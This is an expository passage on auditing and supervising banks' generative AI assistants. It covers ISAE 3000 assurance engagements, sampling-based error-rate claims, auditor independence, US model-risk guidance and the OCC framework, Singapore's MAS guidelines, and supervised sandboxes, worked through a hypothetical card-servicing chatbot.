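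$$\sum_{k=12}^{16}\binom{16}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16} \approx 0.038$$

This is fairly strong evidence that the new version is worse at the bank's task, even if the supplier's system card reports higher scores on every benchmark. The validators should still read the answers in all 16 disagreements, because some failures matter far more than others. A less lopsided result wouldn't prove the versions are equally good, so the new version would still have to meet the bank's failure limits.

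Small banks often have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. If the supplier won't keep an old version of the model available, the bank can arrange a second supplier or a way for staff to take over. If the supplier won't provide logs, the bank can record every request and response itself, although it won't know what happened inside the supplier's service. The bank can't produce some missing information itself, such as which subcontractors receive its customers' data. In that case, it can remove the data from its requests or decide not to use the model for that purpose.

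## Outside auditors and the conclusions they may give

A bank can hire an accounting firm to give an opinion on the bank's AI assistant, just as a model supplier hires one to report on its security. The bank's board or a large corporate customer may want an opinion from outside the bank. Before accepting the work, the firm has to determine which statements about the assistant it could support.

### Deciding whether to accept the work

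Accountants in many countries follow the same international standard, ISAE 3000, when they give assurance on anything other than past financial figures. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is one national edition. The United States has its own attestation standards, but their core sections build on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*. The changes to the American standards described in the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) would apply only to work that begins from June 2029.

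Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may take the job only if the subject is identifiable. "The bank's AI" is too vague, but "the card assistant, with this prompt and this model, from January to June" is specific enough. The auditor also needs suitable criteria that the report's readers can see, and a realistic prospect of getting the evidence. Finally, the work needs a rational purpose, which is doubtful if the client mainly wants to put a respected firm's name next to its product.

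Suitable criteria have five qualities. The table applies them to the claim that the assistant's answers are accurate.

| Quality | Problem with "its answers are accurate" | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the result helps readers decide something | A spelling mistake could count as much as a wrong fee | Count errors that affect what a customer pays |
| Completeness: nothing is missing that would change the decision | An answer can give the right fee but omit an exception | Count such omissions as errors |
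| Reliability: different auditors would get similar results | One grader accepts "roughly 3%" for a 2.75% fee and another doesn't | Write a marking guide with examples |
| Neutrality: the result is free from bias | The bank could leave out questions that the assistant handles badly | Include every fee question in the logs |
| Understandability: readers can tell what the result means | "Accuracy score: 98.7" could mean many things | Report wrong answers per thousand |

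Two sets of criteria can both be suitable and still give different results. In the standard's example, one firm measures customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months.

If only part of a subject has suitable criteria, the auditor can report on that part, as long as readers won't think the report covers the rest. For example, an auditor might report on the answers a bank's AI assistant gives about fees but not on its advice about disputed transactions. The auditor should also ask whether the bank proposed limiting the report to fees because the assistant does worse on everything else.

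Auditors may also lack evidence. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, and an auditor can't examine conversations that nobody recorded. If the bank restricts access so much that the auditor expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the auditor must decline the engagement unless the law requires it.

### What each level of assurance requires

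The auditor's main worry is giving a clean conclusion on a claim that is materially wrong. ISAE 3000 calls this engagement risk. For a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor has to reduce it to a low level, while limited assurance leaves more of it. American accountants call the first kind an examination, as in the definitions published by CAMICO, and the second a review. (Neither corresponds to the AI Assurance Levels proposed for frontier developers.)

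| Step | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify where the claim is likely to be wrong | Identify and assess the risks that the claim is wrong |
| Checking how the bank produced its figures | Consider the process | Examine the controls over the process, and do more than ask staff whether they exist |
| Gathering evidence | Often rely more on interviews and trends, and check fewer items | Check more items, and test any controls that the auditor relies on |
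| Responding to signs of an error | Do extra work until it is clear whether the claim is materially wrong | Revise the risk assessment and the planned tests |

Limited assurance ranges from raising readers' confidence by just more than a trivial amount to falling just short of reasonable assurance. Readers therefore need a summary of the work to judge how much they can rely on the conclusion.

A bank can't make a vague claim acceptable by asking for limited assurance, because limited and reasonable assurance both require a suitable subject and suitable criteria. The auditor also can't respond to insufficient evidence by switching from reasonable to limited assurance. If the bank has lost its conversation logs for March, for example, the auditor might give a positive opinion "except for" that month, or no opinion if the gap is too serious. If the evidence shows that the claim is badly wrong,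 the auditor gives an adverse conclusion.

### Two claims about the same assistant

Suppose the bank wants an opinion on two claims about its card assistant. The first is that three controls operated from January to June: staff approved every refund above $30, a second person approved every change to the prompt, and the assistant received each new tariff by the day it took effect. The second is that the assistant's answers are accurate.

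The bank's records already contain most of the evidence for the first claim. They might show 1,800 refunds above $30, 26 prompt changes and 4 new tariffs. The auditor can check all the prompt changes and tariffs, and a sample of the refunds. Two auditors would nearly always agree on whether a refund has an approval dated before the payment. The auditor may also be able to use published criteria, such as those for SOC 2 reports on security controls. The AICPA is updating these criteria, and comments are due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG expects the new criteria to cover AI, according to *The future of SOC reporting*.

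The second claim is much harder to support. At 200,000 questions a month, the assistant gave 1.2 million answers in the half-year, and nobody recorded what the right answers would have been. The auditor would need people who know the tariff to work out the right answer to every question in the sample. The claim also sets no limit on errors. If it means that every answer was right, the auditor could not prove it without checking all 1.2 million, and a single mistake would disprove it.

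The claim about controls is also easier to support because it is narrower. All three controls could work perfectly and the assistant could still misread a tariff that had arrived on time.

### Can an auditor give an opinion on outputs?

The American accounting and consulting firm LBMC argues in *Can We Truly Audit AI?* that outside auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around generative AI, but not on its outputs. Because the outputs can vary, LBMC argues, no auditor could be confident that they are complete, accurate and free of misstatements. An auditor could instead check that the prompt is protected from tampering, or that staff reviewed the outputs as the organisation requires.

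Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* argues instead that auditors can assess the system itself through a structured, risk-based audit, which combines checks on the surrounding controls with direct tests of the system's behaviour. Its example is an imaginary credit-scoring system called SmartLoan-App. The auditor tests fairness by comparing approval rates between groups of applicants, and reliability by re-entering old applications and checking that the system produces the same scores.

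This example makes auditing look easier than it would be for a chatbot. SmartLoan-App isn't generative, and it either approves applicants, rejects them or refers them to staff. An auditor can count these results, but would have to judge each of a chatbot's answers. Some of the proposed tests also use small samples. To check security, the auditor would inspect about 5 to 10 data-handling operations. If one operation in ten were unprotected, a sample of ten would miss the problem 35% of the time. Such a small sample makes sense only if the same software protects every operation in the same way.

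Compact also associates direct testing with reasonable assurance, and reviews of controls and documents with limited assurance. This doesn't match ISAE 3000, where the level of assurance depends on how far all the evidence together reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion. Reasonable assurance sometimes requires tests of controls.

A bigger weakness in LBMC's argument is that the answers the assistant gave from January to June are now fixed records, like letters staff wrote then, even though it may answer future questions differently. Auditors already sample the work of staff, who are inconsistent too. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence that the bank's claim contains no material error, so auditors can give it even if some answers are wrong, provided the claim allows for them.

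A claim about an AI assistant's error rate has to define the population of answers, what counts as an error and the threshold. For example, a bank might say that fewer than 0.5% of its assistant's 240,000 answers about card fees from January to June misstated a fee or left out an exception that affected what the customer would pay. The claim would also name the model and prompt version. The bank could measure the error rate and have the auditor check the measurement, or the auditor could measure it directly.

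Suppose the auditor draws 1,500 of these answers at random and has people grade them against the tariff in force on the day. If they find two errors, the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.42%, which supports the claim. With three errors, the bound is 0.52%, so the sample doesn't support the claim, even though only 0.2% of the sampled answers were wrong. The auditor would then need a larger sample, under a rule set before the grading began. For reasonable assurance, the auditor also has to check that the logs are complete and the graders reliable.

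The opinion would apply only to that population and version. It would not cover disputed transactions, and it would provide little evidence about July's answers if the supplier had changed the model. If the supplier instead replaced the model during the period, at the end of March, an error rate of 0.1% before the change and 0.7% after it would average 0.4% over equal numbers of answers. The claim would then be true for the half-year but false for the version that customers now use. The bank should therefore make a separate claim for each version.

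LBMC is right that auditors can't vouch for what an assistant may say next. But they can give an opinion on a defined set of past answers, which supports Compact's side of the argument. A bank might not pay for such an opinion, because people would have to grade all 1,500 answers.

Both sides have a commercial interest. LBMC sells help with AI governance and preparation for SOC 2 examinations, which concentrate on controls. Compact's diagram of the audit process comes from KPMG, which sells technology assurance. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* promotes a different product, an "agreed-upon procedures" report, in which an accountant carries out the checks the client has agreed to and reports the results without a conclusion. The accountant might report that 1,497 of 1,500 answers matched the tariff, and leave readers to decide whether that is good enough. This work is attestation under American standards,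 but it isn't assurance under ISAE 3000.

### A prototype for outside reviews

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed a full procedure for outside reviewers in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (January 2026) and set five requirements for it. A review should examine both how people built the system and what it produces, and should cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved. It should also come with clear instructions, lead to specific recommendations, and have evidence that it is usable and effective.

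The prototype has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a grid of good practices, and a template for the report. The reviewer uses the grid to grade each practice and its results from "lagging" to "industry-leading", then gives the whole system one of four ratings, including one for cases where the reviewer had inadequate access.

Two of the researchers tried the procedure on a tool for tagging business documents that a large company had abandoned and a tool for allocating housing that a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the tagging tool and seven about the housing tool. The interviews turned up problems that output tests would probably have missed. The company had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and a designer said the team was "building something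 that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people later on but had no way to find out.

The researchers also presented the procedure to two outside experts from the financial industry. Both thought that professionals could apply it, and one said it promoted "a mutual understanding of what good looks like". The housing user was less comfortable with the questions, which seemed so far from everyday work that the user said, "I don't know if I was helpful". This user also doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. Other participants worried about the time and money such reviews would take.

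The trials are only weak evidence that the procedure works. The experts judged it after a 10-minute presentation, and its designers ran both trials. They didn't collect the tools' data, performance results or documentation, so they barely tested the half of the procedure that deals with outcomes. "Inadequate access" might have been the right rating for both tools. Kim and colleagues don't describe either tool as generative, so it is unclear how well the procedure would work for a chatbot.

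The grid may not meet ISAE 3000's requirement that criteria be reliable. In one row, a system earns "basic" if it "somewhat fits" the business model and "intermediate" if it "mostly fits". Two reviewers could easily disagree about which grade applies. A good next trial would have two teams grade the same system separately and compare their results.

### Why some accountants avoid the word "assurance"

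Kim and colleagues use "audit" for a check on outcomes, usually after launch, and "assurance" for a broader process that runs throughout development and helps the team improve the system. An accountant might call much of that help "consulting". Under American and international standards, "assurance" also brings formal duties, such as independence and a written conclusion.

The word "assurance" can also cause legal trouble. Danielle Supkis Cheek, an accountant at the software company Caseware, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that it is a regulated term in many cases. Caseware uses "evaluation report" instead, because a company can misuse "assurance" in some places. "Attest", the usual American term for this kind of work, has a similar problem because some state accountancy laws define it differently than the profession does, according to the AICPA's *Statements on Standards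 for Attestation Engagements* (2016).

A firm that chooses the wrong title for its report could break a licensing rule or imply that it followed a standard when it didn't. "Evaluation report" is safer because it doesn't commit the firm to any particular standard, but it is less informative. Readers have to read the report to find the standard, the reviewer's qualifications, and whether it reaches a conclusion.

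### Independence and who pays

The international ethics code for accountants lists five threats to independence. An auditor may have a financial interest in the result (self-interest), check their own earlier work (self-review), promote the client's cause (advocacy), grow too close to the client (familiarity), or come under pressure (intimidation). The procedure in Kim and colleagues' study could create a self-review threat if one firm advised a team during development and later rated the system.

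The client usually pays the auditor and often helps to set the criteria. Supkis Cheek describes a "scope negotiation", in which the vendor first considers which risks it is trying to guard against. Vendors know their products, so it makes sense to ask them, but they have a reason to leave out whatever their products do badly. Under ISAE 3000, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if its intended readers helped to choose the criteria. For the card assistant, the board's audit committee could hire the auditor and approve the definition of an error, rather than leaving both to the department that runs the assistant.

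Competition between auditors can also lower quality. The Journal of Accountancy (2026) noted in April that technology vendors had made SOC reporting more efficient in some ways but had also led to promises of "fast and easy" reports. A bank that receives such a report can ask how many hours the auditors spent and which items they tested.

AIUC-1, the newer certificate for AI agents, has its own conflicts of interest. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AICPA and AIUC describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. But AIUC offers certification, auditing and insurance, according to Fieldguide (2026), which holds one of its certificates. An insurer that pays for failures has a good reason to look for faults, though AIUC may also gain from issuing more certificates. KPMG has had one of its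 agents certified and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, argues that the certificate's value will depend on how well its structure, governance and market acceptance hold up.

### Competence and accreditation

The partner who leads an ISAE 3000 engagement must be skilled in assurance and know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. The partner keeps that responsibility even when an AI specialist is brought in. Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY suggests pairing an auditor with an IT professional, which he calls a "two-in-the-box mentality". For the card assistant, the partner wouldn't need to know how to train a language model, but should understand why 300 questions written from 30 templates provide less evidence than 300 unrelated ones.

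In accreditation, a national body assesses whether a firm is competent to certify others against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. According to Sensiba, the American body ANAB granted its first accreditation for that standard in September 2024. More firms have followed, including Aprio. O'Bannon (2026) reported Aprio's accreditation in July in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*.

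ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certification firms, came out only in 2025, after ANAB had begun accrediting them. Compact describes it as a useful step, but narrow and not yet widely adopted. It covers audits of AI management systems rather than individual AI systems, and nobody has yet aligned it with ISAE 3000 or SOC 2. An accredited firm may therefore be good at checking a bank's AI policies but have no experience grading a chatbot's answers.

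As a first step, the UK government's September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance proposed a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for individual practitioners. A bank that needs an auditor before these are ready can ask each candidate firm who would be on the team, which generative AI systems its members have tested, and how they would grade a small sample of the assistant's real answers.

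## How financial supervisors examine generative AI

If a bank won't hand over its logs, an outside auditor can decline the work, but a supervisor can order the bank to produce them. The supervisor also decides what to examine and doesn't need the bank's agreement on the criteria. Its examiners have limited time to cover the whole bank, so they spend much of that time checking work that the bank's own validators and auditors have already done.

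### The stages of an examination

An OCC handbook archived in 2009 lists the points of contact between examiners and a bank: an entrance meeting with management, communication during the examination, an exit meeting, a written report and a meeting with the directors. These stages would still suit an examination of a chatbot or a loan book. Suppose OCC examiners visit an imaginary national bank that runs the card-servicing assistant from the earlier examples.

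Some weeks before the visit, the examiners send a request for documents. They might ask for the inventory of AI uses, the assistant's purpose and permission statement, the latest validation and audit reports, a list of incidents, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. It helps to ask for both the current inventory and the version from six months ago. If 40 of the 140 current entries were added in the fortnight after the request arrived, the bank probably wasn't keeping the inventory up to date.

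At the entrance meeting, managers describe how they control the assistant. The examiners then interview people separately, including some who weren't at the meeting. They might ask the assistant's owner, a validator and a call-centre team leader the same question, such as who is allowed to switch the assistant off at a weekend. If the three gave different answers, the examiners would learn more from that than from the written procedure.

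The examiners can't look closely at all 140 uses. OCC's *Internal and External Audits* recommends sampling a cross-section of a bank's audit work, preferably from high-risk and problem areas, areas that are growing or shrinking fast, technology audits, and activities new to the bank. A generative AI assistant often fits several of these descriptions.

Choosing by risk works much better than choosing at random when only a few uses are dangerous. If 3 of the 140 uses can move money and the examiners pick 8 at random, they have an 84% chance of missing all three. But examiners learn little from a sample chosen by risk about the other uses, including whether the bank put them in the right tier, so they can add a few low-tier uses picked at random. If they check 10 and all are in the right tier, up to about a quarter of the rest could still be in the wrong one. But three or four mistakes in 10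 would be reason enough to distrust the bank's whole tiering process.

According to the OCC's *Community Bank Supervision*, validation combines inquiry, observation and testing. Each makes up for a weakness in the others. If examiners ask about refunds above $30, managers will say that staff approve every one. Watching staff for an hour gives a better idea, though people take more care when watched. To test the claim, examiners can match refunds to approvals, as an auditor would.

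The OCC's *Examination Planning and Control* requires examiners to keep working papers that document their findings and leave an adequate audit trail. For a generative system, these papers should include the full conversation and the model version.

At the exit meeting, before the report is final, the bank can correct mistakes in the examiners' findings. Suppose the examiners found nine refunds without an approval. The bank might show that seven of the approvals were in a separate complaints system, which leaves two. The examiners can then ask why those two were paid without approval, and whether this was a rare slip or a sign that refunds can bypass the control. If the bank later reports that it has fixed the problem, they can test refunds paid after the fix rather than accept a revised procedure as proof.

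### What examiners were asking in mid-2026

*Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters story in The Daily Record in June 2026, described the questions the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun to ask in routine examinations. Examiners wanted banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about vendors, client data, human oversight and "kill switches" for shutting a system down. One source said AI now comes up in every bank examination.

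The story relies on three unnamed people. The OCC did not respond to Reuters and the Fed declined to comment, so it is unclear how consistently examiners ask these questions. The table adds examples of strong and weak answers.

| Subject | Evidence that would help | Answer that should worry an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk uses | A map showing each system's owner and permissions | "Those are only pilots", when the pilots serve real customers |
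| Vendors and their subcontractors | The bank's own tests, and a list of who receives which data | One supplier's certificate, with nothing on its subcontractors |
| Client data | Results of attempts to reach another customer's records | A line in the prompt telling the model not to reveal them |
| Human oversight | The share of planted errors that staff caught | A 100% sign-off rate |
| Shutting the system down | The time taken in the last rehearsal | A procedure that nobody has tried |

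According to The Daily Record, a central concern is that AI systems may do or access more than they should, and examiners were asking whether tools could access or infer data beyond their authorised limits. Inference is much harder to control than access. A bank can block its assistant from the field that records a customer's illness, but the assistant may still infer the illness from card payments to a cancer clinic. The bank can't block the payments too if the assistant needs them to do its job. An examiner could ask whether the validators tried to prompt such inferences, and what the assistant does with them.

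Examiners also wanted to know who has the authority to intervene. A fast shutdown switch is of little use if it takes an hour to find someone allowed to use it. Suppose a fault makes the card assistant issue four wrong $30 refunds a minute. If the night team needs 50 minutes to reach the only manager who can suspend refunds, the assistant will have paid out $6,000 by then. A simple fix would be to let the night team suspend refunds first and explain afterwards.

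One source said that examiners ask whether banks have an exit strategy in case of a safety breach at a vendor. For the card assistant, the plan might be to send customers' questions to the call centre. The assistant answers 200,000 questions a month, or about 6,700 a day. At five minutes each, these would take about 560 hours a day, or about 70 people working eight-hour shifts. Unless the bank can find those people within hours, its plan cannot cover the full service, though it may cover lost cards and other urgent requests.

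At the time, examiners were gathering information rather than restricting particular uses. They relied on existing rules for outside suppliers, consumer protection and model risk, and the model risk rules had just changed.

### How the American documents fit together

From 2011, American banks based their model validation on guidance the Fed calls SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Fed numbers the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC numbers it Bulletin 2026-13. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

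It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software that is not based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so the definition can cover some of a bank's systems and not others.

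| System | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical model that estimates whether a borrower will default | Yes | It produces a quantitative estimate from a statistical theory |
| A neural network that scores card payments for fraud | Yes | It is AI, but neither generative nor agentic |
| A language model that writes letters to rejected borrowers | No | It is generative |
| The rules-based agent that pays suppliers' invoices | No | It follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them |

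The guidance can cover only part of a process. Suppose the model that predicts default rejects an applicant because of high debts, but the language model writes a letter that gives a short credit history as the reason. The guidance covers the score but not the letter. US law still requires lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing credit, so an examiner could object to the letter on legal grounds.

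Banks still have to manage generative AI even though the guidance leaves it out. The footnote says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell takes this to mean that the general expectations for banks still apply to generative and agentic tools.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance states that failing to comply with it will not lead to supervisory criticism. Supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk.

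Some of its principles would suit generative systems too. It describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts who have the skill, independence and standing to get things changed. It says validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need prevents this, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank could apply the same exception to an assistant it has to replace in a hurry, as long as it sets an end date so that the exception doesn't become the normal way to launch.

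Supervisory guidance on aggregate risk is stricter for older models than for generative ones. Under the Federal Reserve document, sound practice involves assessing model risk in aggregate, including several models' reliance on the same data or methods. The OCC's later framework for generative AI implies no such requirement. This seems backwards, because a bank's credit models may come from many different teams, while most of its chatbots run on models from two or three suppliers.

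Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists four documents that the April change also took away from examiners: the 2011 guidance, a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, and the OCC handbook's booklet on model risk. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies promised to ask for the public's views "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, but such a request creates no rules.

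State supervisors followed on 16 September, when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released questions, document lists and risk tiers for state examiners. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that the release gives institutions a clearer view of how examiners may assess AI. A bank that knows which documents examiners may want can identify missing ones in advance. It can also write them just for the visit, so examiners need dates and logs as well as policies.

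The OCC issued its framework as Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November, about six and a half months after the April guidance. It is for the OCC's own examiners, who oversee national banks. State supervisors and either the Fed or the FDIC normally oversee state-chartered banks, and their examiners don't use the OCC's framework. Two banks with the same assistant from the same supplier may therefore face different questions from examiners.

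### The OCC's six pillars

The OCC framework has 16 components, such as privacy and cybersecurity, grouped under six pillars. Some components belong to more than one pillar. The last column gives a question an examiner might ask about the card assistant.

| Pillar | What it addresses | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may carry out | May it refund a fee twice in one year? |
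| Risk | The consequences if its output or action is not fit for purpose | What would a wrong tariff cost customers in a day? |
| Control | Measures that may prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | What stops it from changing an address? |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Who read last month's error report, and what did they do? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures while critical work continues | How would customers block a lost card if it went down? |
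| Assurance | Evidence that the controls continue to work | Which controls has someone independent tested since the last model update? |

The assurance pillar has four components: testing, documentation and auditability, internal audit and independent challenge, and risks from suppliers. To satisfy it, a bank needs evidence that controls *continue* to operate effectively, so a validation report from before launch is not enough. Morrison Foerster adds that the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is.

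An examiner can easily test a bank's documentation by picking one refund from several months ago and asking the bank to reconstruct it, from the customer's first message to the approval of the payment. If the bank can do this for five refunds picked without warning, its records are probably in good order. If it needs a week and the supplier's help for each one, it would struggle to explain a fault that affected thousands of customers.

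Supplier risk makes sense as part of assurance, although it could easily have gone under the control pillar instead. Much of the evidence about a third-party model comes from its supplier, so an examiner has to ask whether the bank has that evidence and how the bank checked it.

The framework puts reporting and transparency under oversight, although Morrison Foerster notes that internal reports may include assurance results. They may also cover exceptions to controls, incidents and compensation for customers, so readers can compare test results with customer outcomes. If the board's papers show perfect test results while the complaints department is refunding customers for wrong answers, either the tests are missing something or nobody is comparing the results with the refunds.

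Under resilience, the framework also covers AI agents from outside the bank. A customer may soon use their own agent, which the bank had no part in building or testing, to dispute a fee through the bank's chat window. An examiner could ask whether the bank can tell an agent from a person, and whether the agent can do anything the customer hasn't authorised.

The OCC states that the framework doesn't establish supervisory expectations. The agency tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and says banks needn't define a separate appetite for AI risk. For example, a wrong refund is an operational risk whether a person or a chatbot makes it. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks are not expected to use the document to assess themselves. Many will sensibly do so anyway, because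 it shows what examiners may consider.

The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. If a bank made the same claim, an examiner would want to see what the reviewer had changed.

### Are banks left guessing?

The American Banker opinion piece that asked whether banks can name the person behind every agent also criticises the April guidance. It accepts that the old framework didn't suit large language models and was slowing thoughtful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It argues that examiners will still ask how a bank monitors, tests and challenges its generative AI, and that banks would have to answer without knowing what counts as a good answer.

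The piece supports this by noting that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although it was labeled guidance. It infers that such documents carry full supervisory expectations whatever the agencies call them. That goes too far, because the Act concerns which documents agencies must send to Congress, and it covers some policy statements that are not binding. But the practical point is fair, since a bank that expects an examiner to ask about something will prepare for it whether or not it is compulsory.

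American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks must deal with AI risks whether or not guidance covers them, because criminals are adopting AI faster than traditional governance can keep up. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, with state attorneys general who want firmer action from Congress.

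The main defence of the federal approach is that formal guidance could soon be out of date. The sources in The Daily Record said AI is advancing far faster than regulators normally learn and write rules. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely. Even so, Michelle Bowman of the Fed said in May that regulators should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future".

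Generative AI changes quickly, which is a good reason not to prescribe techniques. A rule written in 2023 about how to test a chatbot's answers might not have covered assistants that can issue refunds. The pace of change is a weaker reason to avoid firm expectations altogether, because many of the questions examiners ask don't depend on the technology. Whatever model it uses next year, a bank should be able to say who can stop a system, which data the system can reach, and when someone last tested the approval step. The agencies could set firm expectations on these few points without prescribing methods.

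Firm expectations can also create unnecessary work. A small bank that uses AI only to summarise meetings could end up filling in forms designed for an assistant that moves money. The OCC tries to avoid this by telling examiners to consider a community bank's size, complexity and risk profile. A short list of firm expectations could also avoid it by applying only to systems above a certain tier.

The November framework addresses part of the criticism, since national banks can now see what their examiners may consider, but it doesn't specify the consequences of poor answers. Suppose a bank launches the card assistant without any independent testing. The April guidance doesn't apply and the OCC framework sets no expectation, so an examiner can insist on testing only by showing a breach of the law or an unsafe or unsound practice. Some examiners might treat the missing tests as sufficient grounds,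 while others might wait until customers lose money. The higher bar for formal criticism described in the Law360 report makes waiting more likely.

### Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

Singapore's MAS tells firms directly what it expects in its guidelines on AI risk management. It issued the final version on 7 October 2026, and the guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027. The November 2025 draft drew on a 2024 review of banks. It covered generative AI and agents as well as older forms of AI, and dealt with board oversight and with controls from development through to changes after launch.

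MAS may consider how well a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's overall risk, although a breach is not an offence and brings no fine. The American agencies, by contrast, have said they will not criticise a bank for departing from SR 26-2. A Singapore bank therefore has a much stronger reason than an American bank does to close a gap before an examiner finds it. MAS examiners can also write clearer findings by comparing the bank's practice with the guidelines.

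The drawback of this approach is that MAS has to write its requirements a year before they apply, and suppliers may replace a model several times in that year. General requirements, such as keeping an inventory and naming who is responsible for it, should still be suitable after such changes, but detailed testing requirements might not be. The more general MAS keeps the testing requirements, the more its examiners will have to rely on the same kind of judgement as the OCC's examiners.

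The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, has proposed 12 sound practices for AI in finance. It has no legal power over banks, so the practices matter only if national authorities adopt them. Common practices would be most useful for banks that operate in several countries. A bank that runs the same AI assistant in Singapore and New York could prepare one set of evidence for both supervisors, if the supervisors agreed on what an inventory or a validation report should contain.

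| Document | Written for | Generative AI | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (April 2026) | Mainly large US banks | Left out | Departing from it brings no criticism; unsafe practices still may |
| State supervisors' resource (September 2026) | State examiners | Included | Supports examiners' work |
| OCC framework (November 2026) | OCC examiners | Main subject | Sets no expectations for banks |
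| Singapore guidelines (from October 2027) | Financial firms | Included | No fines, but MAS may count how well a firm follows them |
| Financial Stability Board practices | Authorities and firms in many countries | Part of AI in finance | Depends on national authorities |

### Trials under a supervisor's eye

Some supervisors invite firms to try out AI systems before an examination while the supervisor watches, so that both sides can find problems when they are still easy to fix.

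In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, and the technology park Cyberport announced a sandbox where banks could experiment with generative AI in a controlled setting. For the first round, the HKMA selected 15 uses from 10 banks out of more than 40 proposals, covering risk management, fraud prevention and customer service. Cyberport supplied computing power, and the HKMA gave the banks feedback as they worked. A second round in October 2025 included 27 uses from 20 banks, with more emphasis on using AI to check the output of other AI. The HKMA also published practical lessons from the first round for banks outside the sandbox.

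The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, runs AI Live Testing for firms with a system that is nearly ready for the market or already entering it. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA and a technical partner, the British testing company Advai, discuss with each firm how to test its system and what risks to watch for. The scheme covers AI in general, so some of the systems may not be generative.

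The two schemes produce different evidence. In a sandbox, a bank can try attacks and deliberately broken documents without hurting anyone, but it has to guess what customers will ask. A live trial shows what customers actually ask, including questions nobody anticipated, so it needs limits. In a live trial of the card assistant, the bank might offer it to 2,000 customers, require staff to approve every refund, and agree beforehand which failures would end the trial.

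In either scheme, the supervisor helps the firm test its system but doesn't approve the system or certify the result. The firm remains responsible for the system and must still obey the law. A small trial also can't show much about rare failures. If the 2,000 customers each ask one question a week for eight weeks, they will ask 16,000 questions. A fault that exposes another customer's data once in 50,000 answers has a 73% chance of never appearing in that trial. At the assistant's full volume of 200,000 questions a month, it would happen about four times a month.

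Trial conditions also tend to make the system look better. Firms apply with projects they are proud of, assign their best staff, and know that the supervisor is watching. They may later change the model, raise the refund limit or move the staff to other work. An examiner who visits a year later should treat the trial as evidence about the version tested and ask what has changed since.

The supervisor faces a risk as well. Officials who helped a bank plan its tests may find it awkward to criticise those tests later, much as an auditor would after advising on the design of a control. A supervisor can reduce the problem by sending different people to examine the bank. It can also set rules on how firms describe their participation, because a customer who reads "tested with the regulator" in an advertisement will probably assume the regulator thinks the assistant is safe.

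## Deciding whether a system is ready to launch

A firm that takes part in a supervised trial still has to decide for itself whether to launch. It may have test results, an audit report, supplier documents and comments from pilot users, and these may conflict. The decision will depend less on who argues best in the final meeting if the firm settles beforehand what evidence would justify launching.

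### Setting the criteria before the results

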